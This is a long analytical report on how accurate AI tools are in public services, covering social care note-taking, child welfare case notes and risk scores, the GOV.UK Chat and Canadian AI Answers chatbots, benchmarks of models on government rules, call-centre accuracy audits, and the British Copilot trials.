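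Some faults are almost impossible to find by checking one note at a time. Researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) found that language models played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when generating and summarising case notes. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men. A social worker might accept a mild description of one woman's needs as reasonable, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares many notes about men and women with similar needs. The study doesn't show that British councils' tools share this bias, because it is unclear which models they use.

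The public also seems to care about review. Jed Meers of the University of York told the CELCIS webinar about an experiment in which English carers read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool wrote a summary and a social worker checked it. A third version also had an AI summary but mentioned no check, and it scored much worse on nearly every question about fairness. The checked AI version scored better than handwritten notes on transparency, but worse on privacy and on whether the person was treated as more than a case. The carers weren't told how thorough the check was, and they might have been less comfortable if they had known it could be a two-minute skim.

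The government plans to test its next tool more thoroughly. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), a post by the ministry responsible for English councils, describes a successor to Minute that will start with housing officers and expand to other frontline services in 2027. The ministry will run continuous automated tests of transcription, summaries and bias. The tests could catch an invented remark about suicide by comparing the summary with the transcript. But if they cover only the drafts, they won't show which errors officers correct and which they leave in the record.

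Budget pressure could leave less time for that work. One manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to find out whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reported in November 2026 that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 social care jobs that the county council is cutting. Morgan, by contrast, said that Dumfries and Galloway had not introduced its tool to save money and would not use the time it freed to give social workers more cases. That policy gives them a better chance of checking the drafts properly.

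### A model that reads case notes for progress

An agency can also use a language model to read case notes already on file. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested this with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that some families stayed under its supervision longer than necessary, and wanted to know whether software could track their progress.

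For each family, a caseworker writes a plan with specific activities, such as a father learning to control his anger, and records every call, visit and meeting in the case notes. The researchers took 100 cases with 6,031 notes and removed the names. They used Llama 3.1, a small model that ran on their own computers, to summarise each note and identify whether it showed the family completing or working on an activity in the plan.

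One of the researchers read all the notes and answered the same question, consulting two colleagues from the agency about unclear notes. The results therefore show how far the model agreed with a researcher, not with the families' caseworkers. In the table, Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column was calculated for this report from the published rates.

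| Length of case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Notes without progress that the model marked as progress | Share of the model's "progress" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 21% |
| 146 to 232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 23% |
| 233 to 387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 26% |
| 388 to 840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 35% |

The model missed only 13% to 15% of the notes that showed work on the plan. Its main fault was labeling notes as "progress" when the researcher found none, especially in longer cases. In the longest cases, about a third of its "progress" labels were wrong. A manager who relied on them would overestimate the progress of the families with the most complicated problems.

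Some of the errors had simple causes. If a plan mentioned strengthening a family's "support system", the model tended to count any kind of support. Because the names had been removed, it also credited one parent with things the other had done. It missed progress when a note referred to a hospital by its initials or used the name of a psychiatric form. A larger model with a glossary and the real names would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

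Other disagreements would remain, because people at the agency could not easily settle them either. One plan said the agency would help two separated parents work with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself so that they could arrange visits. From a management perspective, this fell outside her job and might not count towards the plan. However, caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family, so it could also count as progress. In the longest cases, plans also went out of date. A parent under house arrest can't work on a goal about visiting a child, and the caseworker has more urgent things to deal with.

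Moon and colleagues conclude that models can help caseworkers find themes in a long file but should not decide whether a family is making progress, because that takes discretion grounded in social work training. The mediation example supports this conclusion well, but the agreement figures are weaker evidence because only one person labelled the whole set. If two experienced caseworkers had also labelled the notes independently, their rate of disagreement would have shown how much of the model's disagreement with the labeller came from model error and how much from ambiguity in the question.

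The researchers' colleagues at the agency suggested a more modest use, in which a model would detect when the notes no longer matched the plan and prompt the caseworker to revisit it. A false alarm would then waste a few minutes of reading. The model would still need accurate notes, and if a transcription tool had drafted them, the model could repeat the tool's errors.

### The wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

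The best-known evidence that child welfare staff do not always defer to software comes from an older kind of tool, a statistical risk score used at the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which reports to investigate. An investigation burdens the family, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger. To help call workers decide, the county introduced the score, which estimates how likely an investigation is to lead to the child's removal from home.

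The call workers described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) have the caller's account and hundreds of pieces of administrative data about the children and adults involved, including any criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. The score condenses the administrative data into one number. The county meant it to help when a call gave too little information about the risk to a child. County guidelines strongly encouraged workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases, but the decision remained theirs.

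For a time, the system miscalculated some of the scores, which created a natural experiment. Unlike the planted errors in Los Angeles, these errors appeared while call workers were handling real reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score on the screen with the one the system should have shown, and then looked at the worker's decision. They found that workers overrode erroneous recommendations. If workers had followed the screen blindly, wrong scores would have influenced them as much as correct ones. Moon and colleagues cite this finding along with similar results from other studies of caseworkers.

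The workers could do this because they had other evidence about the same family. If the score was low but the caller described a serious injury and the records showed earlier abuse, the worker had a reason to distrust the score. The benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles had no such evidence when a suggestion misstated a rule they didn't know.

Allegheny workers' willingness to override miscalculated scores doesn't show that workers would correct for bias in the records behind a score. A miscalculated score may conflict with records that the worker can see. A correctly calculated score can also mislead if the records are biased, for example because agencies have watched some families more closely than others. The worker reads those same records, which may therefore seem to confirm the score. Moon and colleagues cite audits of several child welfare models that found racially biased inputs.

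*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* goes too far in concluding from the same study that people and software did better together than either did alone. Its evidence is that a larger share of the families the county investigated went on to receive services after the tool was introduced. Other things may have changed at the same time, and the figure leaves out the children whose cases the county did not investigate. The study also describes call workers in the tool's early years. Later workers may never have screened a call without a score, and could be less willing to overrule one.

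### A score beside the evidence, a note in place of it

A call worker in Allegheny could compare the risk score with the caller's account and the family's records. A social worker can check an AI draft against their own memory of the visit and, for a few weeks, the transcript. Working from memory, they are likely to notice an invented remark about suicide, at least on the same day. They are much more likely to miss an omission, because a fluent summary gives them little reason to recall what it left out. A social worker with six visits to write up on a Friday may also not remember who said what.

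Someone who reads an AI-written case note later is less able to check it than the colleague whose name is on it. They never met the family, and the recording has probably gone, so even a careful, sceptical reader may have nothing to compare the note with. Because of the name, they will treat the note as their colleague's account, whereas a call worker at least knows that a risk score came from a computer.

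A recording can also displace a social worker's correct observations. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* describes a two-week trial of an AI note-taking tool with four South Korean social workers who visit older people at home. The social workers found and corrected the tool's errors while re-entering the notes into their usual systems, and it reminded them of information they had missed. But they also began to compare their own observations with the recording and the AI's citations, which gained a kind of authority over what they had seen. Four people are too few to show how common this is. A microphone doesn't pick up a freezing flat or an empty fridge unless somebody mentions it, so those facts may never reach the file if the social worker treats the transcript as the complete account of the visit.

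Councils could measure much of this without planting any errors. The recording, the AI draft and the final note all exist for a few weeks after each visit, until the supplier deletes the recording. In that time, and with the family's consent, a second social worker could list the important facts from a random sample of recordings. Comparing the list with the draft would give the tool's rate of fabrications and omissions. Comparing it with the final note would show how many of those errors the first social worker had corrected. The council should also ask the social workers separately what they saw on the visit, because the recording doesn't capture that.

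## Answers from government guidance: accuracy tests in Britain, Canada and the United States

Testers can check an AI answer about official guidance against the guidance itself, which stays online, whereas the recording of a social work visit may be gone by the time somebody needs to check the AI summary. Britain has done this on a large scale with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses the guidance on the government's website to answer questions. It serves the public, but like a caseworker's assistant, it has to find the right rule and explain it without leaving out a condition.

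### How GOV.UK Chat writes an answer

A public record from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, describes the October 2025 version of GOV.UK Chat, which uses retrieval-augmented generation. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. The developers exclude those likely to contain personal data and others unsuited to a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000. They split these into roughly 700,000 passages and keep the headings so that the model can tell, for example, which benefit an income limit applies to.

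When somebody asks GOV.UK Chat a question, a language model from Anthropic first sorts it, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer. For the last kind, the system searches for passages close to the question in meaning and ranks current, authoritative pages higher. The model then writes an answer, under instructions to use only those passages. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an account by the team that built the chatbot. A language model checks the answer for advice, tone and quality before the user sees it, with links to the source pages.

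### What 90% accuracy means

In two pilots, 10,136 people asked the service 23,838 questions on the website, and 641 people asked it 2,670 questions in the government's phone app. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. It attributes the rise to the work of the service's data scientists and to better models, but doesn't specify whether the two figures come from the same questions.

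Subject experts and automated tools score the answers. The developers track accuracy and completeness separately, but the published figure appears to combine them, because an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content. This test is stricter than checking for false statements, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only some parts of a question. The remaining 10% therefore includes both fairly harmless answers, which include a note that the guidance doesn't cover everything, and answers that leave out a condition without any warning.

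The chatbot also answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the answers it gives, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. A developer can raise accuracy by making a chatbot refuse more often, so the two rates should be read together. Flanagan, a writer for the British consumer group Which?, was refused an answer when she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, even after she rephrased the question.

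Outside testers have found errors more serious than a refusal to answer. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026, and *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes three of the answers. One, about bank interest and tax returns, was correct and useful. According to another, someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, but the rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

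In the third question, an imagined pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to pay back their winter fuel payment. The answer began with a confident "No". But the charge depends on total income, and a pensioner with a little rent or interest could pass the £35,000 threshold. The chatbot then suggested checking this and linked to the right page, but anyone who stopped at the first line would miss that advice. The chatbot can ask clarifying questions, and this was a good occasion for one. LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, though its sample was small.

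Tax advisers reported the same fault to the tax authority. HMRC's *Guidance Strategy Forum notes* (2026) record that officials agreed to investigate why the chatbot gives a definitive answer before the context. Putting the condition first would probably prevent some mistakes, even with the same facts in the answer.

More accurate answers also take longer. The chatbot takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, partly because the newest models have been more powerful but slower. People in the tests were more satisfied when the developers simulated faster answers. The developers could make the chatbot feel faster by showing the answer while the model is still writing it. Users would then see the "No" in the answer to the pensioner some seconds before the sentence that qualifies it. They would also read the first lines before the final check had finished, so the developers would have to redesign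 their safeguards.

### Canada's 95%

AI Answers, a chatbot that the Canadian government is testing on its website, downloads federal web pages when a question arrives to avoid relying on stored copies that may be out of date. Its answers are meant to have at most four sentences and a single link. It limits conversations to three questions because models tend to drift in longer ones.

Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reports the first trial, in June and July 2025, in which experts reviewed 800 questions and found 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French. In later trials, Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) found 95% accuracy on 994 questions and 96.7% on 1,155, although software scored 174 of the 1,155. The office also writes that experts reviewed 13% of the 1,763 questions in the first trial, which would be about 230, not 800. Either sample is large enough to put accuracy above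 90%, but too small to show much about a one-point difference between languages. The office calls its consistency across English and French rare, since French answers typically have a 20% higher error rate. If the office means a relative difference, however, the first trial's result was typical, because the error rate was 5% in English and 6% in French.

Reviewers in the same trials rated answers "golden" if they were fully correct and useful. Only 66% of answers met that standard in the first trial, and 80.5% did in the second. So in the second trial about five answers in 100 contained an error, about 80 were golden, and the other 14 or 15 fell in between. Some of those had only a minor flaw, such as a link to a general topic page, the most common complaint in the third trial. Others may have left out something the person needed.

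For this reason, 95% for AI Answers and 90% for GOV.UK Chat don't show that the Canadian tool is better. Under the British rule, which counts incomplete answers as inaccurate, AI Answers could have scored between about 80% and 95% in its second trial. The users also differed in what they asked about. Immigration was the most common subject in Canada, while tax was among the most popular after GOV.UK Chat's launch, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). To rank the two designs, somebody would have to run both on the same guidance and questions and have the same people mark the answers.

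In the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), Gil Côté, who manages AI Answers, made a comparison closer to that. He said ChatGPT got about 56% on a standard set of questions that people ask on Canada's website, but he didn't give AI Answers' score on the same set. AI Answers ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, in the trials, so if it does much better than ChatGPT, its search system and instructions are probably a good part of the reason.

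The four-sentence limit may reduce accuracy. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested general chatbots on information from the GOV.UK website and found that some buried the answer in unrelated detail. When its researchers made the models answer concisely, factual accuracy fell. Models that were generally accurate also sometimes gave badly wrong answers, which an average score can hide.

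### Ten models searching the web

Many people ask a general assistant instead of a government chatbot. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten general-purpose models on 4,097 questions drawn from 576 official web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. The questions cover federal, state or provincial, and local government. Each has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scores only if it picks all the correct options and no others. A language model wrote the questions, and two researchers checked each one against its source page.

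The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right, and the weakest, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, got 45%. Average accuracy fell from 66% on federal questions to 57% on local ones. The models could search the web but didn't have to. They searched more for local questions, likely because their training data probably contained less about local rules.

The table shows five of the ten models. The figures without search for the Gemini models and GPT-5.4 were calculated from other results in the paper.

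| Model | Questions on which it searched | Accuracy with search disabled | Accuracy with search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 73.2% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.8% | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.5% | 66.5% | 62.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 75.0% | 32.0% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | over 99% | 42.7% | 51.1% |

Across all ten models, search raised accuracy by an average of 10 points. Searching more often did not guarantee a good score, since Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for almost every question and still came last. The quality of the searches seems to matter. When the researchers ran each question through the search engine once and gave the models the top three results, accuracy rose by less than one point. Models that ran their own searches could reword a query and try again. That result doesn't carry over directly to GOV.UK Chat, which searches a vetted collection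 rather than the whole web, but it gives agencies reason to doubt that adding a single basic search to a model will make its answers accurate.

For a typical question, between 63% and 71% of the links that a model cited led to official government sites. This share is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score but was in the lower group for official links, while GPT-5.4-mini was in the higher group and got only 57% of the questions right. An official link may lead to a page on a related topic, or to a state's page when the city has its own rule.

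When Liu and colleagues then gave the models the correct source page for each question they had failed, the models corrected more than 95% of their mistakes. In 34.5% of the failures the model had not searched, and in another 37.6% it had searched without finding the page. In most of the rest it had found the page and still picked the wrong options. Even with the page supplied, GPT-5.4 incorrectly answered a question about an Australian childcare subsidy for secondary school pupils. It correctly quoted the rule, which covers children who need supervision and are either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. It then chose an option that extended the subsidy to anyone aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision.

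Better retrieval would therefore help a great deal, though perhaps less in an office than in this test. The researchers kept only questions that a single page could answer, so providing that page nearly gave away the answer. A client's question may depend on several pages and on facts about the client that aren't on any page.

### Food assistance rules

Two smaller American projects show which benefit rules cause errors. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a pilot benchmark of 30 questions on SNAP. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model, averaged about 40% without access to policy documents. If that means 12 correct answers out of 30, the figure is only a rough estimate, with a margin of error running from about 25% to 58%.

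Models handled basic income limits well but struggled with recent changes in the law, differences between federal and state rules, and households subject to several rules. For example, SNAP's general work requirements stop at age 60, but under the new law a separate time limit for adults without dependants applies through age 64. An assistant that confuses the two could wrongly tell a 62-year-old that the time limit does not apply to them, and they could lose their benefits as a result.

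In 2024 tests on SNAP and Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, researchers scored older models' answers from one to five. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, answers to the general question of who qualifies averaged 4.2 for being current and specific to the state, but 2.0 for completeness. The rules the models gave were mostly relevant, but they left others out. Newer models probably do better, but Vals AI's SNAP benchmark used different questions, so any improvement since 2024 is hard to measure.

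### Five hundred wrong answers a month

An office that puts 10,000 questions a month to an assistant that is 95% accurate will get 500 wrong answers before anyone checks them. At 90% accuracy, it will get 1,000. The Los Angeles caseworkers were right only 18.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion. If the office's staff did no better, about 400 of the 500 errors would reach clients. The true number would probably be lower because the Los Angeles questions were unusually hard, but human checking clearly wouldn't catch all 500.

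The most serious errors are those people act on and can't easily reverse. A link to the wrong page wastes a few minutes, but a person who believes that giving away a house is tax-free may sign it over and learn about the bill later. Wrong advice that puts an eligible person off applying for a benefit may be worse still. An office could have experts mark extra samples of answers about eligibility, deadlines and debts, where even a 2% error rate might be too high.

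A chatbot can also repeat a mistake to everyone who asks the same thing, whereas human advisers are more likely to make different mistakes. The 500 wrong answers might come from 50 questions, each asked by ten people. Such repetition makes the harm more systematic but easier to repair, particularly if the fault lies in the guidance. Canadian reviewers found that some federal pages were out of date, including instructions for submitting forms. Correcting such a page corrects the answer for everyone, but until then, a test that only compares answers with the published page will count the outdated answer as accurate.

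### How accurate are human advisers?

Ian Murray, then Britain's minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory's *AI is exposing the organisation*, a consultancy paper, objects that a human adviser can ask for more information, look up the person's details or pass the question to a specialist. Canada has unusually good evidence on the accuracy of human advisers, because its auditors tested the tax agency's call centres.

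For the Auditor General of Canada's report *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025 to ask general tax and benefit questions. They also reviewed a sample of recorded calls from the public, some about the caller's own account.

| Subject | Auditors' calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
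|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% accurate | 50% accurate | 93% accurate |
| Benefits | 56% accurate | 89% accurate | 98% accurate |
| Business taxes | 54% accurate | 80% accurate | 71% accurate |

The 17% accuracy rate applies to the auditors' own questions rather than a normal day's calls, though it is the figure most likely to appear in an argument for chatbots. General questions make up only about 20% of the calls that agents answer. Weighting the two kinds of recorded call by their share of calls gives about 84% accuracy on individual taxes. The auditors reached the same figure when they rechecked a sample of calls that the agency had already assessed. The same workforce is therefore 17%, 50% or 84% accurate depending on the questions, a far wider range than the gap between GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers.

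The auditors also put six tax questions to AI tools. The agency's own chatbot, Charlie, answered two correctly, and other publicly available tools answered five. Six questions are too few to be conclusive, but together with the test calls, the results suggest that good AI tools already answer general tax questions more accurately than call-centre agents. They don't support Murray's broader claim, because most callers want help with their own account, which a public chatbot can't access.

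People can be much more accurate when they have time. In the CIVI study, five volunteers with a search engine and no time limit averaged 93% on 150 of the questions, compared with 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Canadian agents have different incentives, because accuracy and completeness make up only 9% of their performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule make up 45%.

The tax agency is now considering AI to help agents give accurate answers, a senior official told members of parliament in October 2025, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Tax agency looking at AI, training to help call centre staff* (2025). The Canadian Digital Service has also considered offering AI Answers to call-centre agents. An agent who gets half of general tax questions right has a lot to gain from a tool that is right 95% of the time, but is poorly equipped to notice when the tool is wrong. To find out whether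 agents catch those errors, the agency could repeat the auditors' test calls with some agents using the tool and others without it. The agency's own quality reviews would be a poor substitute, because its reviewers rated every business tax call in one sample accurate and complete, while the auditors found that agents had left something out in half of them.

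## Office assistants for civil servants: the British Copilot trials

Many civil servants in head offices do work such as following long email threads and writing briefings for ministers. This is harder to assess than a call-centre agent's answers about published rules, which an auditor can check against those rules. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into ordinary office software. It later announced that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day, a figure based on what users themselves reported.

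### What Copilot can reach

Copilot works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and has a chat window. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), it uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer from documents the user has permission to open. Most organisations in the trial blocked its web access so that it relied on internal material, which is usually much less tidy than published guidance.

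Suppose an official has to advise a minister on late payments to small firms. She could ask Copilot to find what her department has written about them, summarise a meeting she missed, analyse a spreadsheet of complaints and draft the advice. The search might return an old draft, and the meeting summary might omit the lawyers' only objection.

Copilot can search only the folders that the civil servant using it is allowed to open, so it will miss useful papers stored elsewhere. It can also find confidential papers in folders that somebody forgot to restrict. A department therefore needs to check who has access to its files before switching the tool on.

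### Three evaluations of one product

Two departments in the cross-government trial also published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The three reports therefore describe overlapping trials of the same product.

| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
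|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 in 12 organisations | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Evidence from users | 7,115 survey replies | 300 one-week diaries, 13 interviews, 6 people observed doing set tasks | 1,716 survey replies, 19 interviews |
| Comparison group | None | 5 people doing the same tasks, 6 interviewed | 2,535 survey replies from staff without licences |
| Main measure | Users' estimates of time saved per day | Users' estimates of time saved per task | Time that staff said they spent on eight routine tasks |
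| Result | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes a day |

The Department for Business and Trade wrote that productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation and that it had collected little productivity data. Its staff also reported saving about as much time as everyone else. The second result therefore doesn't show that Copilot failed in that department, although people often contrast it with the first as if it did.

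### Where the 26 minutes comes from

The Government Digital Service asked users how much time they saved per day on average, with ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, except the top range, which it counted as 60 minutes. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third chose a range above half an hour.

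People who answered the survey probably used Copilot more than those who didn't. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, but about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those staff saved no time, the average for everyone with a licence would be nearer 21 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade asked users for more detail: for one week in November 2024, they recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department sensibly counted the time spent on a task as lost if the user threw the output away or did the task only because they had Copilot. Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of tasks gives about 24 minutes per person per working day, close to the 26 minutes above. Without those two corrections, the same calculation gives more than 50 minutes.

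The second correction is a little harsh, because a brainstorming session that wouldn't otherwise have happened may still be worth having. But it shows how much the result depends on what users are asked. They may remember a quick summary but forget the half hour they spent generating an unnecessary image.

The diarists each recorded only about one Copilot task a day, so the 24-minute figure is right only if a typical use saved nearly half an hour. That is plausible for writing up a long meeting, but less so for an email, where users thought Copilot saved them about 12 minutes on average. The diary asked for answers in hours, which probably made the estimates less reliable, and the department had to remove some entries because people had typed minutes instead.

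### Faster summaries, worse spreadsheets

To check the diaries, the Department for Business and Trade watched 11 people do set tasks. Six people, three of them with Copilot, analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a slide. The other five, three of them with Copilot, summarised two reports and wrote an email about them. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot then scored the work from 1 to 5.

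| Task | Accuracy with and without Copilot | Quality with and without | Minutes with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 | 25:01 and 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 10:47 and 18:30 |
| Summary of reports | 4 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 | 12:37 and 41:34 |
| Email | 4.3 and 4 | 4.7 and 3.5 | 7:30 and 7:43 |

Copilot users wrote better summaries in less than a third of the time, but their spreadsheet work was slower and worse. The groups were tiny, so one slow reader among the two people without Copilot could explain much of the 29-minute gap on summaries. Three whole-number scores can't average 1.5, so either the marker gave half points or some results in the table come from only two people.

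The department concluded that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias in the self-reports was therefore small. That seems too generous. Diarists thought Copilot saved them 36 minutes on a typical piece of data analysis, but the people observed in Excel took over four minutes longer with Copilot. Diarists also thought it saved them 12 minutes on an email. The observed email took less than eight minutes without Copilot, and the difference with it was 13 seconds, although the diarists may have been writing longer emails.

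The slides show more clearly that work can be fast without being good. In the diaries, Copilot saved 48 minutes per presentation before the corrections and nothing after them, partly because people discarded its output. Consistent with this, the observed slides were produced quickly but were bad, and they would have counted as a success in a survey that measured only speed.

All three trials used versions of Copilot from late 2024 and early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. The finding of poor spreadsheet work is probably the most out of date. A department testing a newer model could repeat the exercise with 100 people instead of 11, which would cost little compared with thousands of licences.

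### The comparison group at Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions had by far the largest comparison group. It asked staff with and without Copilot how long they spent each day on tasks such as writing emails and looking for information. Staff with Copilot reported spending 10 minutes less. After the department adjusted for differences in grade, job, age, health and attitudes to AI, the gap was 19 minutes.

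Almost all of that increase came from adjusting for interest in AI. The department argues that enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's benefit. This is possible, but staff described their initial interest after months of the trial, and those who had come to like Copilot may have remembered being keener than they were. If so, the adjustment could have added a bias instead of removing one.

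The department describes the 19 minutes as the total saved per day, but it looks like an average per task. The department also gives a saving for each of the eight tasks, from 9 minutes for writing up meetings to 26 for searching. Those eight figures average 19 minutes and add up to 155, so somebody who did all eight tasks would save more than two and a half hours a day.

That is not credible, and the users' own estimates don't support it. When the survey asked directly how much time Copilot saved them, 27% said less than half an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 30% said more than an hour. Those answers average about 37 minutes a day when calculated with the method used for the cross-government trial.

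Some single-task results are also odd. Staff with Copilot supposedly saved 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, but the diaries at Business and Trade show that scheduling took longer with Copilot. The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different jobs, or estimated their time differently, in ways the adjustments missed. The survey is decent evidence that Copilot users feel they spend less time on routine work, but its estimates of how much less are unreliable.

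The evidence on quality was also self-reported. Users were about half a point more satisfied with their own work on a seven-point scale, but nobody independently assessed the work. In Colorado, all eight adjudicators called their tool useful, but reviewers found no clear improvement in what the adjudicators wrote with it.

Random allocation would have avoided most of these difficulties, and Business and Trade came close to it. About 70% of its licences went to volunteers, and it gave the other 30% to a random sample of staff to make the pilot more representative. It could have compared this sample with similar staff who were not selected, but instead compared it with the volunteers on satisfaction, hours of training and number of tasks recorded. It found no difference in satisfaction. However, only about 54 of the 300 diaries came from the random group, a response rate of roughly 18%, against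 35% for volunteers, and staff with no interest in Copilot probably didn't keep diaries.

### Fabrications that users noticed

The Department for Business and Trade asked its diarists whether they had encountered "any false or misleading information presented as fact". Of the 300, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% weren't sure. Most of the others didn't answer. About a third of those who gave a definite answer said they had encountered it.

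The 22% figure is the share of surveyed users who noticed a fabrication, not the share of outputs that contained one. If users had an even chance of noticing, about 44% of them had received at least one fabrication. If the chance was one in four, 88% had. The figure would be zero in an office where nobody checked anything, and it might rise if a department trained its staff to check more carefully, even if the tool stayed the same. The question also didn't cover omissions, which are harder to spot.

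Users spent less time checking about half of the emails and meeting notes than they would have without Copilot. This may be because Copilot's drafts were cleaner than their own, or because they deferred to it. Some interviewees said they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. This is reasonable for a private reminder, but a colleague may find a private note months later if it is saved in a shared folder.

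At the Department for Work and Pensions, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. People who attended a meeting can judge the accuracy of its notes fairly well. But staff also valued the summaries for catching up on meetings they had missed, and people who weren't there can't tell what a summary leaves out.

A small American study looked more closely at how people check AI output. The General Services Administration, which runs buildings and purchasing for the US government, gave about 250 employees access to Google's Gemini for 90 days from October 2024. Halfway through, evaluators interviewed 10 of the 13 heaviest users for GSA's *Learning about employees’ experience and support needs while using AI*. The users knew that Gemini could be inaccurate or incomplete and stressed that a person should review its output. How they reviewed it varied with the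 task and their experience.

They also found that Gemini did better with small, concrete jobs, such as summarising one part of a document. Smaller jobs should also be easier to check, since the reader has less to compare. The study didn't measure how many errors users caught, and the ten enthusiasts were not typical staff. But if the heaviest users had no common way of checking, the rest of the agency is unlikely to have had one. GSA recommended giving staff rules of thumb, which seems more useful than reminding them again that AI makes mistakes.

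### Searching a department's own knowledge

The trials measured how long staff thought they spent looking for things, which is narrower than the claim, often made by vendors and ministers, that assistants help officials share what they know. Staff in the Business and Trade diaries estimated that they saved about 40 minutes per search, and searching was the largest saving at Work and Pensions. Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) also lists finding information and knowledge management among the clearest benefits of its trial.

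None of the three British evaluations tested whether Copilot's search found the right document. Some users at the Department for Work and Pensions complained that it returned irrelevant files because of a single matching word. Some participants in the cross-government trial tried Copilot agents, which are assistants that an organisation connects to its own documents. When the documents were in a OneDrive folder, the agents had difficulty identifying which ones they had used for an answer.

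Officials who can't see the source of an answer can't tell whether it comes from current policy or from a draft the minister rejected, which is a serious weakness in a tool for searching internal guidance. Microsoft added agents partway through the trial, so the Government Digital Service left them out of its formal research, and later versions may well do better. The Home Office's policy search tool, which covers a smaller and more orderly set of documents, still has no published error rate.

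One user at the Department for Work and Pensions was glad to no longer have to ask colleagues for help, because it saved their time too. It probably did, but a colleague might also have mentioned that the policy was about to change, or that another team had tried the same idea and dropped it. If staff stop asking each other for help, a department could search faster but share less knowledge, and a survey of time saved would measure only the faster searches.

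A proper test would resemble the ones for public guidance. Policy owners could agree on the answers to 100 questions about their department's internal rules, including several rules that changed recently. Staff would answer them with the assistant or with the ordinary search box, and the evaluators would record errors as well as how long staff took.

### Preparing advice

Copilot seems to have been least useful for policy advice itself. In the cross-government trial, the professions with the lowest satisfaction also saved the least time. Policy teams had trouble using it for nuanced work and for sources with several conflicting opinions. At the Department for Business and Trade, people in legal and policy roles got minor benefits on simple tasks but didn't find it particularly useful for their main work. One said that when dealing with legal text, "it's important that every word is right".

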